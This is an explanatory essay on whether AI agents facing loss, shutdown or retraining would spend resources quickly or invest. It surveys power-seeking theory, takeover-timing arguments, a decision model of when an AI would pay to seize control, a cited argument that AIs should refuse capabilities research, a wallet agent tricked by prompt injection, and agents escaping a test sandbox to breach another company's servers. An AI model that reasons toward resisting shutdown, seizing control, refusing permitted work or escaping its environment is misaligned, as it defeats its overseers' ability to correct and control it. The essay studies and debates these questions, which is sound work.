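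Another route is a company that holds the assets, with the people who register it as owners on paper and an AI system making the decisions. The Idaho and Utah laws don't change companies' own legal personhood. Liebman cites a law review article in which Linda Halsey argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal status of "autonomous corporations" run by AI. Ohio's bill would partly close this route by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers. Pearson adds that an agent could pay a person to open an account for it, and that laws that treat agents and humans differently are hard to enforce because each can act for the other.

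Money is less useful when it is held outside the banking system. Pearson calls such wealth trapped, because its holder can't use it to buy property or enforce contracts. An agent also needs computing time to run, and people sell that for ordinary money through companies that governments can regulate. A government that can't find an agent's wallet may therefore still be able to stop the agent from buying computing time.

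### Shutdown, refusal, theft and retraining

An agent's owner is the most likely source of loss. Salib and Goldstein explain that a developer would switch off even a partly useful system, because one whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. Developers also retire models for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users kept their accounts and saved conversations, but anyone who had built a routine around that model's habits had to start again with another.

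In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models, but did not commit to acting on those preferences. Storing the weights costs little, so the company has little reason to break the promise to keep them. But that promise does not cover keeping a model running, or preserving any money, accounts or memory that an agent built on it had controlled. A model also could not sue Anthropic for deleting it.

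A platform can cut off an agent even when its owner is happy with it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser included an agent that could shop inside users' Amazon accounts. A similar dispute arose in China between the messaging service WeChat and ByteDance's AI assistant Doubao. Zhang and Xu (2026) use both disputes as examples in *Delegation Rights*, without judging who was right. Online shops may worry about fraud, server load and lost advertising, while a messaging service also holds the private messages of people who never agreed to let an agent read them.

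American law on such refusals is unsettled. The Supreme Court narrowed the main federal computer-crime statute in 2021, and a federal appeals court ruled on automated collection of public web data in 2022. Zhang and Xu point out that much of this case law concerns outsiders gathering data, whereas a shopping agent acts inside a user's account with the user's permission. If the shop refused the agent, the user in the opening example would keep her account and could still buy everything by hand, but the agent's maker would lose whatever it had spent on making the agent work with that shop.

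Outsiders can also take an agent's holdings by talking to it. In November 2024, the creators of an agent called Freysa gave it a crypto wallet, told it never to release the money, and let anyone pay to send it messages trying to persuade it otherwise. More than 480 attempts failed. Then one participant convinced it that its function for sending money was meant for receiving it, and it transferred the whole pot, about $47,000. The game's rules allowed this, but a thief could use the same trick. Someone who controls an asset only through a password or key loses all of it once an outsider gets the key or persuades the holder to use it.

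The outsider may be another AI agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. As Pearson points out, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI. An agent whose data or keys were on a hacked server could not sue anyone, though its user might.

Retraining has no close parallel among farmers or mining companies. A developer can retrain a model to pursue different aims, and the model may keep the same accounts. Legally, nobody has lost anything, but money the agent was saving for one purpose may now serve another. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite an experiment showing that such changes can go further than anyone intended. Researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws, and it also began to give dangerous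 advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that a user hire an assassin to deal with marital trouble. An agent saving for a distant goal would therefore have to allow for the possibility that routine updates, as well as deliberate changes, might alter its goals.

In the continuous-time formula, the loss risks from these four sources add together. The cases above show that each kind of loss can happen but not how often, and the formula requires those frequencies.

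### What a platform's veto does to investment

For most agents today, the investor whose security matters is a person or a firm. The woman with the shopping list decides whether to spend an evening teaching the agent her preferences, and the agent's maker decides whether to adapt it to a particular shop. Zhang and Xu model these decisions. The parties in their model are the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform. In their model, the AI system itself invests nothing.

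Each party first spends money or effort that is useful only for this arrangement. The user sets up tasks and checks the results, the agent's maker makes the agent more reliable on that platform, and the platform builds security and fraud checks. The three bargain over the value they have created only after making these investments. The platform can then threaten to block the agent unless it gets better terms, which puts it in the same position as the car maker in the hinge example.

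The model splits the value by a standard rule, the Shapley value. It imagines the parties joining in every possible order and gives each the average of what its arrival adds. If V is the net value when all three cooperate, and the other letters stand for what each pair could produce without the third party, the agent maker's share is

(2V + UA + AP − 2UP) / 6,

where U is the user, A the agent's maker and P the platform. If the platform can refuse automated access, UA is zero, because the user and the agent's maker can do nothing together without its permission. If users have a protected right to delegate, UA is positive.

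Suppose V is 120. The user and the platform can produce 60 without the agent, because the user can shop by hand. The agent's maker and the platform can produce 30 without the user, perhaps through an assistant built into the shop. With a protected right to delegate, the user and the agent's maker can produce 24 without the platform's cooperation.

| Share of the 120 | Platform can refuse the agent | User has a right to delegate |
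| --- | --- | --- |
| User | 40 | 44 |
| Agent's maker | 25 | 29 |
| Platform | 55 | 47 |

Suppose the agent's maker can make an improvement that adds 10% to every total it has a part in. V rises by 12, but the maker's share rises by only 4.5 if the platform has a veto and 4.9 if it doesn't. If the improvement costs 4.7, the maker will invest only when users have the right to delegate. The same reasoning applies to the user's effort, so a veto lowers investment by both. Even without a veto, each invests less than would be best for the group, because each bears the full cost of its investment and keeps only part of the gain.

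With unrestricted access, an agent's maker may spend too little on safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 and would prevent expected harm of 12 to the platform and to other people, such as leaked messages or fraud. In the model, that harm reduces V, and the maker bears only a third of any change in V. The maker therefore gains only 4 from the safeguard and will not pay for it. If the platform cannot refuse the agent access, nobody else can insist on the safeguard.

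However, the agent's maker bears the same third of the harm when the platform has a veto. In Zhang and Xu's main simulation, expected harm is slightly lower under the user's right to delegate, because the agent's maker invests a little more. They also compared the two rules across a range of conditions, assuming a higher starting risk and that, with a right to delegate, only 15% of the agent maker's investment would go towards security. On those assumptions, the veto worked better in about 46% of the cases they tried. The case for the veto therefore depends partly on how careless one expects agent makers to be.

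Under their preferred rule, a platform would have to admit any agent that met a published standard and could refuse any other. The standard would include the user's explicit permission, a way to withdraw it, records of what the agent did and limits on the data it collects. This gives the agent's maker a reason to invest in safety, but in the example above, protected access is worth only 4 to the maker (29 minus 25), so it would not pay more than that to qualify.

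In the simulation, welfare was 19.5% below the best possible under the veto, 17.5% below under the unconditional right and 9.5% below under the conditional rule. Even then, the best standard was stricter than the agent's maker would choose to meet without a subsidy or some other help. Zhang and Xu say the simulations are illustrative. They chose the inputs and did not estimate them from any real platform. The published figures are also inconsistent, because putting the best-case investments into the model's own formula gives an output of about 16.8, but the paper lists 12.39. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about the size of any effect, and the argument about incentives has to be judged on its reasoning.

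Zhang and Xu's model does not cover an agent with no user or firm behind it. Pearson describes several ways this could happen. Someone might release an agent on purpose, or its creator might die while it was still running. Its only legal owner might be a shell company with no assets, or a chain of agents creating other agents might grow too long to trace. Nobody would be left to make the investment decisions in the model, and whether such an agent built anything lasting would depend on how it weighed the risk to its own holdings.

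## Would AI agents with insecure holdings extract and spend instead of building?

An agent with no user or firm behind it would have to weigh the risk to its holdings alone. An agent that manages a budget for someone may have to do this too, if that person lets it choose between using the money now and putting it into something that lasts. The evidence on farmers and mining companies suggests an argument about how such agents would choose:

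1. The agent cares about later results, in the sense that they affect what it chooses.
2. It may lose its holdings before those results arrive.
3. Building things does not lower the risk of loss.
4. Losing its holdings would set back its goal.
5. So the agent prefers quick payoffs to slow ones, and more strongly as the risk rises.

This is a conjecture by analogy, and any of its four premises could be false. Most published arguments about advanced AI systems address a related choice, whether to seek power or resist shutdown, but several are relevant to these premises.

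### Running a search or building a tool

Suppose a research institute gives an agent a block of computing time to look for better battery materials. The agent can use it to search tonight. By morning the institute will have a list of candidates, and nobody can undo that progress. Or the agent can use the block to write and test a program that makes all its later searches more efficient. The program is a long-term investment, and it helps the agent only for as long as the agent can use it.

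Extraction would mean using up something that would yield more if used slowly. An agent that expected to lose access to a data service next week might send it so many requests today that the service blocked it. Agents often can't save computing time, because unused time usually lapses. They could save money instead, but someone could take that too.

Say that the search tonight yields 100 units of progress, and that the tool yields 10 a month, starting next month, while the agent keeps it. If the monthly loss risk is p and there is no other discounting, the loss-risk formula gives the tool a value of

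10 × (1 − p) / p.

| Monthly loss risk | Chance of loss within a year | Value of the tool | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 11% | 990 | Build |
| 5% | 46% | 190 | Build |
| 9.1% | 68% | 100 | Either |
| 10% | 72% | 90 | Spend |
| 20% | 93% | 40 | Spend |

The two options break even when the risk of loss is about 9% a month. That is very high by the standards of farms and mines, but the agent can tolerate it because the tool pays back its cost in ten months. A tool that yielded only 2 a month would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 2% a month, or 21% a year. As with the farmer's two projects, insecurity first rules out the investments that take longest to pay back.

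If developers replaced a model after 20 months on average, and the risk never changed, the monthly risk would be 5% and the agent should build. But developers sometimes announce a retirement date. An agent that knew its date would get 200 from the tool with 20 months left and 90 with nine months left, so it would build early and spend near the end.

The example also assumes that nobody can take away what the spending achieved. That is true of a list of materials, but it would not be for an agent whose job is to keep a website running. One night's computing time cannot keep the site up next year, so this agent has no quick payoff to choose.

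### Agents with short horizons

An agent may not care about anything that happens after its task ends. If such an agent's task ends in three months, the tool is worth at most 30 to it, even if its holdings are safe. It would build the tool only if it cared about results for more than ten months with no risk of loss, or for about 15 months with a 5% monthly risk.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar point about power-seeking. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to get and use extra computing power, even if it would help. He sees no strong commercial argument for building AI systems that plan over unlimited periods, but some tasks, such as managing retirement savings or helping a company grow over five years, need fairly long horizons. He adds that a system could acquire a long horizon that nobody intended,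 for instance by learning to avoid harm, including harm in the distant future.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that unintended AI motivations may often take few resources to satisfy. For example, a system might want a high score on its current work and have no interest in influencing later models. Such a system would spend its computing time on whatever raised the score.

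An observer could easily mistake an agent with a short horizon for one with insecure holdings, because both run the search and neglect the tool. Impatient farmers and farmers with insecure land rights are easy to confuse in the same way.

### When losing the tool does not set back the goal

A farmer who loses her field usually loses it to someone who will not farm it for her benefit, but an AI agent may lose its tool to a successor that uses it for the same purpose. If the institute replaces its model and asks the new one to keep looking for battery materials, the tool keeps producing results and the change doesn't set back the first model's goal.

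Let s be the share of losses in which a successor with the same goal inherits the tool. The risk that the tool stops serving the goal is then p × (1 − s). If p is 10% and half of the losses are such handovers, this risk is 5% and the tool is worth 190. Even if only one loss in ten were a handover, the tool would be worth slightly more than the 100 from spending.

An agent's reason to build depends on whether its successor will have the same goal, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models that speed up AI research are building their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that the company will discard each model once it has a better one. Retraining can also turn the tool to another purpose, and everything except the search that ran last night can then be redirected.

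Copies can also protect the tool. A second copy of a program can do the whole job if the first disappears, whereas a second field does not help a farmer grow the first field's crop. Suppose the institute keeps the tool on two computers, and each copy has an independent 10% risk of being lost each month. The tool is then worth about 137, because it keeps working until both copies are gone. If the institute also restores a lost copy each month, the tool disappears only when both copies are lost in the same month, a 1% risk, and its value rises to 990.

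A second copy helps only when the risks to the two copies are separate. If eight of the ten percentage points came from decisions that would remove both copies at once, such as the end of the project, the tool would be worth only about 114 even if lost copies were restored every month. Splitting one tool into ten smaller ones that each yield 1 a month would make the agent less likely to lose everything at once, but the average payoff would still be 90.

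Copies of the agent raise a further doubt. Carlsmith notes that copies of one model are likely to share long-term goals, but each copy might instead want power for itself in particular. Such a copy would see it as a loss if another copy inherited the tool.

An agent might also accept some losses because its goal includes doing what people want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the example of a dog that has found something disgusting to eat. The dog wants to eat it, but once his owner tells him to drop it, he would rather obey. An agent could likewise prefer to keep using the institute's computing time, but prefer to hand it back if the institute asked, so the possibility of being asked would not push it to spend the time quickly. A thief or a rival agent would still be a threat, so an agent like this might neglect the tool only where theft was common.

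### Building to become safer

The argument also assumes that building leaves the risk unchanged. Insecure farmers in western Ghana plant cocoa because planting strengthens their claim. An agent might do something similar by making itself hard to replace. If the battery tool were useful enough to make the institute less likely to switch to another model, and the monthly risk fell from 10% to 9%, the tool would be worth 101 and the agent should build it.

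The effect could also go the other way. Suppose the monthly risk is 5%, but an agent with a large stock of tools and money alarms people and makes them more likely to shut it down. If the risk rose to 10%, the tool's value would fall from 190 to 90. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop. People who suspect that an AI system wants control may shut it down first, and the system, expecting this, has more reason to avoid shutdown. Models of the problem commonly treat the chance of shutdown as fixed from outside, or as the result of near-term dealings between people and the system.

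Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a preprint, uses a fixed chance of shutdown to ask when an AI system would pay to remove that chance. The system earns a reward r in each period, and it values a reward one period later at γ times the same reward now. People shut it down with probability p in each period. Staying under their control is worth

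r / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

which is the loss-risk formula with the first payment made at once. The system can instead take control from people, which costs C and makes it permanently safe. That is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C.

When r is 1, the difference between the two, before subtracting C, is the most that the system would give up to make the attempt. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. The last column of the table is for an attempt that can fail, where the attempt costs nothing but people shut the system down at once if it fails.

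| Weight on next period (γ) | Risk of shutdown per period | Most it would pay to be safe, in periods of reward | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% | It would not pay | No chance is enough |

A patient system would give up almost 49 periods of reward to remove a 1% risk, but a short-sighted one would tolerate a 50% risk. Security is itself a long-term investment, because an agent gives up reward now for benefits spread over the future. So insecurity could lead an impatient agent to spend its resources and a patient one to put them into protection, much as the rivals in the contest model put half of theirs into fighting.

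Saklakov also claims that a misaligned system, one whose goals do not include human interests, would try to remove the risk under almost any reward function, but several of the misaligned agents in his own table of examples do better by cooperating. He argues that stable peace is impossible when a system would lose nothing by seizing control, because people who understood its incentives would shut it down first. This assumes that both sides are rational and know each other's incentives. The model also leaves out legal and cooperative ways for a system to reduce the risk, such as being useful.

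### Would an agent act on the calculation?

The tool example shows what would serve the agent's goal, but not whether an agent would do it. Researchers disagree about that most sharply in the debate over power-seeking.

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, because certain things, such as money, are useful for almost any purpose. This "instrumental convergence" seems to predict that agents would accumulate resources rather than spend them. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and showed that, in certain environments, the best policy for most goals keeps options open.

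Turner and colleagues' proof works by a kind of counting. Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of four conditions, still running in three and shut down in one. If the conditions are given four different rewards at random, shutdown gets the highest reward only one time in four, so most goals favour staying on. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care almost as much about the distant future as the present would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

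The conjecture concerns agents that hardly discount the future, so it is consistent with the tool example. With a 10% risk of losing the tool each period, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values it as much as a secure agent with a discount factor of 0.891 would. If the conjecture is right, it applies to agents that are secure or have found a way to become secure.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much from such results about what agents will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He grants that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it remains to be shown that agents would pursue it regardless of the harm to others.

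He also objects to inferring what agents want by counting conditions. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown condition with nine harmless ones, in which the agent only counts sheep in slightly different ways. The highest reward then falls on a harmless condition nine times out of twelve. Either this trick would divert most agents, so the danger is easy to fix, or sensible agents would see that the nine conditions are much the same, so counting conditions is a poor guide to what they want.

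The objection also applies to the argument about spending. An agent that would gain by using up its budget before a rival got to it might refrain because its user had asked it to be economical. Such an agent might not build the tool either, if nobody had asked for it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power and avoid it even when it would benefit the agent, although, without further assumptions, an attraction to power seems just as likely.

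Turner and colleagues' results concern ideal policies, which training may not produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the argument to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assumed that a trained agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training, and proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. The proof still treats the agent as pursuing a goal consistently.

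Habit could produce quite different behaviour. Thorstad recalls a simple agent that learned to collect keys and open chests with them, then ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where they were abundant, and kept doing so in new settings until it had cleared the forest. Neither the hoarding nor the over-extraction required a fear of loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how this might happen through training that rewards steps towards a result as if they were the result itself. In one example, the human wants the agent to shut down, but the agent gets credit for moving towards shutdown and so has a reason to stay on and collect more. An agent that had learned in this way to value having tools might build them whatever the risk of losing them.

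### Acting early instead of waiting

If an AI system that may lose its resources tends not to wait for slow payoffs, it might also not wait for a better moment to seize power. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a system that has different goals from its developers and knows it is still in training. Such a system might try to seize power while its chances were still poor, because more training could change its goals, and its developers could replace it with a newer model or drop it for commercial reasons. A common worry is that it would instead behave well until it was strong enough to be sure of success.

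The system faces the same kind of trade-off as a forester deciding when to cut a stand of trees. It gains by waiting if its chance of success grows enough to outweigh the risk of losing its opportunity. Suppose the chance is 10% today and will be 10.8% next month. If the risk of being replaced before then is 5%, waiting gives it a 10.26% chance, so it waits. If the risk is 10%, waiting gives it 9.72%, so it has a reason to act now.

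Two other posts make a similar argument. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* imagines a newly trained model that expects to be followed by a retrained version of itself and by a competitor's model, probably with different aims. It concludes that such a model might do best to attempt a takeover even with very poor odds, and that the failure would at least warn people. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* adds that the prize may be large enough to justify an attempt with a small chance of success. Neither post offers evidence about real systems, and the first presents its scenario as possible but not especially likely.

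Both posts also describe how successors could reverse the conclusion. If a later model would probably have similar goals, the earlier one can leave the attempt to it. In the example, if half of the replacements share the goal, a 10% risk of replacement is effectively 5%, and waiting is better again. Similar unintended goals across models would therefore make an early warning less likely, since each model would have less reason to reveal itself.

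*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the opposite prediction. It describes a system that has worked out how to tamper with its own reward mechanism. People might shut the system down if they discovered the tampering, so it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. The disagreement is partly about how quickly such a system's prospects would improve and how likely it would be to survive the wait, and nobody has measured either.

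Several replies to *Can the AI afford to wait?* question the choice it poses. One commenter argues that a system weaker than the rest of the world combined has better options than a doomed attempt at control. It could trade with people, persuade them to give it legal rights, or write down reasons for others to pursue its aims. Its writings might go on influencing people after its developers had deleted it, which would make them a long-term asset that it did not need to keep. Another commenter doubts that AI systems will have fixed goals, and so expects them to worry little about being changed by training.

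The replies also disagree about how rational an early system would be. One predicts that some systems would act rashly and others would wait too long. Another predicts that any system with more than about a 5% chance of success would reason fairly well. Both are guesses, but if early systems are erratic, a good account of their incentives may still be a poor guide to when one of them acts.

Replacement may also be less final than the argument assumes. A comment under *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that a system that saw replacement as death could either take drastic action or accept its fate and try to make its later revival more likely. *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* disputes the idea that seeing other models withdrawn should teach a model to make the most of its one chance, since the developer may keep the weights.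 This reassures a system that cares about its own survival, but a system that cares about finding battery materials soon would gain little from being stored, because it couldn't work in the meantime.

### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

Whether replaceable systems would act early depends on much more than the risk of loss. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith divides the conditions for AI systems to seek power into three groups. The agency conditions are that the system makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them, and considers seeking power among its options. The motivation conditions are that it cares about consequences in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it. The incentive conditions are that seeking power is the better choice once it has weighed everything it cares about.

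Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI risk often neglect an AI's incentives. He uses "going rogue" to mean seeking power in an unintended way, and he compares an AI's best option that involves going rogue with its best option that doesn't. The choice depends on the AI's chance of success, how satisfied it is with the ordinary option, how much it wants what it would gain by going rogue, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, and how much it dislikes the outcomes if it fails. In his example, an employee with an even chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company might decline because she likes her job, would have to live on the run, thinks stealing is wrong or is afraid of prison.

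Insecure holdings affect the first of these four, satisfaction with the ordinary option. The agent with the computing time might also be offered a gamble that yields 300 or nothing with equal probability, worth 150 on average. At a 5% monthly risk, its best ordinary option is the tool, worth 190, so it declines the gamble. At 10%, the tool is worth only 90 and the best ordinary option is to spend, which yields 100, so the gamble looks better. If the agent's dislike of the means is equivalent to a loss of 60, the gamble is worth only 90 to it and it declines in both cases. These numbers are invented, but they show that an agent whose holdings become less secure may do something worse than spend, depending on its other options and its scruples.

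An agent whose ordinary option gets worse may still be unable to take over. Carlsmith points out that much of the classic argument assumed a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such a system would have little reason to worry about failure and could probably find a route it had no moral objection to, so even a mild preference for power would be enough to motivate it. Without that assumption, whether an agent would try to take over depends on the details of its options and motives. A very insecure agent with a poor chance of success and a tolerable ordinary option would still do better to spend its computing time on its task.

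Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet, or nearly meet, the conditions on agency and motivation, because people want assistants that can carry out long projects. He finds the case for the conditions on incentives much less clear, even for superintelligent systems. He therefore favours shaping both what AI systems want and the options they have.

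## What have experiments with AI agents shown?

No published experiment seems to have varied the chance that an AI agent loses its holdings and then measured how much it invests. The most similar experiments vary other things, such as how long a game is likely to last, how much power a rival has, or what a contract protects. Most use language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text), and the money, fish and land in them are imaginary.

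### How patient are language models?

Loss risk adds to an agent's discount rate, so it helps to know how patient agents are when nothing threatens them. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire that offers a small reward now or a larger one later. Psychologists summarize people's answers with the formula

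A / (1 + kD),

which gives the value today of an amount A due in D days. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and under it people mark down the near future more steeply than the distant future. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so $100 due in 30 days was worth about $72 to them. The models' k was three to eight times lower, which makes the same $100 worth between $88 and $95.

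This patience was not stable. Reasoning step by step made a small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models either $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline of one to five years. The deadline works like a date on which the agent is sure to lose everything, so the right answer is the $20,000. The model they studied most closely, a small one from Alibaba's Qwen family, chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its answers depended on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Only leading models, such as GPT-5.4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, were right at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so using a crude rule that failed at longer time horizons.

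The researchers also changed the small Qwen model's patience directly by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. This more than tripled the odds that it would choose the long-term option, but adding the pattern more strongly made its writing worse.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a more basic failure. Waiting should become more attractive as the reward for waiting rises or the delay shortens, but most of the models tested did not follow this pattern, including several that reason at length. The earlier *Utility Engineering* (2025) found more orderly choices. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 up to five years later, and its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve. The fit was better for larger models. The studies used different sums and models, so both may be right.

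Repeated games come closer to testing the effect of risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain more right away by cheating. Suppose a player earns 3 points a round when both cooperate, 1 when both cheat, and 5 when only she cheats. If her partner responds to cheating by cheating in every later round, she does better by cooperating only while the chance that the game ends after each round is below 50%. Cooperating is then an investment in her partner's future cooperation, and the chance that the game ends is the risk of losing that investment.

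Models respond inconsistently to the chance that a game will end. *CoopEval* (2026) found that cooperation in repeated games did not depend on how likely the game was to continue. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers raised the chance of the game ending from 10% to 25% and then 75%. After being cheated, Google's Gemini model went back to cooperating 3.4% of the time at the lowest risk and 1.7% at the middle one. At 75% it always cheated. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the risk rose, and at 75% it always cooperated. An agent that reacts like Gemini might also stop investing when its holdings are at risk. But in this experiment the game ended for both players at once, and neither could lose anything it had saved.

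### Sharing a fishery

Several studies since 2024 have tested whether groups of agents can avoid using up a shared resource. Most build on GovSim, the simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and whatever is left doubles, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

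The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month forever, but an agent benefits from restraint only if the others hold back too, as with boats that share a fishery. In the original study, few models kept the fish from dying out, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catch. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirmed these results and found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o mini failed to preserve the fish but succeeded at a reversed task, in which the group had to clear away harmful rubbish. A model's success in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of its success in another.

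In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents fishing from a shared lake could write their own rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules could fine agents for large catches or expel a member. In the hardest version, the lake could not feed all five agents. They readily drafted rules that would have saved the group, including rules to expel someone, but almost never passed them.

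In these versions, all the agents have equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adds a more powerful one. Four agents share a pool of $120, which again doubles each round, and three of them may each take up to $30 a round. The fourth moves last. As a "boss" it has the same $30 limit, but as a "king" it may take everything that is left. The three weaker agents know that a king can seize whatever they leave in the pool, so this is the closest test so far of whether insecurity speeds up extraction.

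The table shows how often the weaker agents took more than an equal share of what the pool could sustain. Each figure comes from five games.

| Model | All four equal | Boss with a $30 limit | King with no limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 8% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 40% | 50% |
| o3 | 9% | 38% | 68% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 66% | 100% |

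With a king, the weaker agents took too much far more often in four of the six models. The weaker GPT-4o mini agents never did, but that result means little because their king took nearly everything in the first round and ended the game. The pool lasted an average of 4.5 of a possible 12 rounds with a king and 8.2 with a boss, so limiting the strongest agent protected the resource.

However, the measure exaggerates the response. An equal share is an eighth of the current pool, so it falls from $15 when the pool is full to less than $4 when the pool has shrunk to $30. A weaker agent that takes $6 looks restrained in the first case and greedy in the second. A king that depletes the pool therefore makes the others look greedier, even if they take less than before.

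This objection does not apply to o4-mini. Its weaker agents took too much in the first round of every game, when the pool was full and the king had not yet acted, so they may have expected to lose whatever they left. o4-mini's agents were also the greediest when all four were equal. GPT-5's weaker agents usually started in the second round, which suggests they were reacting to what the king had done. Borah describes some of their written reasoning as defeatist because it treated cooperation as futile when nothing restrains the king.

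The word "king" might itself prompt greed, so Borah repeated the game with neutral names such as "Agent D" and got nearly the same results. But he did this only with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models whose weaker agents had not become greedier under a king, so the labels may still have affected the other models. The same model also played every role in each game, so weaker agents based on GPT-4o faced an unusually mild king. That king took about $15 a round until the last round, when it took about $75 and explained that it no longer needed to consider the future.

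Earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, in which agents start with no knowledge of language or economics and learn from rewards by trial and error. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), an agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably, but groups generally did not. The researchers then let one agent out of twelve drive the others away with a beam. It learned to control a territory, kept a healthy stock of the resource there and earned more reward than the others. This agrees with the argument about property rights, and these agents cannot have copied the behavior from books. But the agent had much more power than the others, and the researchers did not vary how secure its territory was.

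Territory can also make attacking more rewarding. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a game in which neighbours can invade an agent's land and permanently destroy its resources. A lone newcomer among aggressive agents often does best by waiting for them to fight and then claiming the losers' land.

### Robbery and enforcement

One recent experiment measures investment when the investor may lose the returns. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) puts two language-model agents in the position of the hinge supplier and the car maker, and compares four sets of contract terms from an earlier experiment with people. An option, which gives one side the right to trade at a price agreed in advance, did not protect the investment when the agents could reopen the deal afterwards.

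People in laboratory experiments often invest more without a firm contract than theory predicts, partly because they expect fair treatment. The same paper cites an experiment in which language models acting as employers chose enforceable contracts where people often relied on trust. Agents that only maximize profit may therefore need enforcement more than people do. The experiment varied the contract rather than the probability of loss, so it can't show how investment would respond to a small rise in risk.

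Enforcement also matters for rules against cheating customers. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which agents selling in the same market divided it between them without being told to, and only strictly enforced rules curbed this. Most of these markets had just two agents and fixed rules.

Theft has appeared in larger simulations too. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds for 15 days, each with ten agents. According to Euronews (2026), the rules banned theft and hoarding, and agents had to earn the energy they needed. Fortune (2026) reports that the world run by Claude models had no crime, while the one run by xAI's Grok had 183 crimes and its agents died out within four days. Each model had only one run, so chance could explain some of the difference. The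 crime counts also do not show whether victims worked less.

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured production as well as robbery. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, each began with ten units of land and two of food. Once a day, each could farm, rob, trade or give something away. The victim of a robbery could fight back or submit permanently to the robber in return for protection. Usually, all the agents eventually came under one ruler. The table gives averages over 85 runs.

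| Share of all actions | Before there was one ruler | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robbery | 39% | 4% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Trade | 13% | 23% |

Farming rose once the agents were secure because robbers went back to work. Each agent had one action a day, so a day without robbery had to go to farming or trade. Farming made up 78% of the actions other than robbery before and 77% after, so there is no sign that fear of robbery had put anyone off farming. The agents also could not improve their land, so they had no long-term investment to give up.

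### Running a business for months

In business simulations, agents have to invest and keep capital. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran an online shop with the same starting capital. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished with 1,264 times as much as the worst. Ten of the 90 runs ended in insolvency, and six of those runs used proprietary models.

Other simulations have found similar weaknesses:

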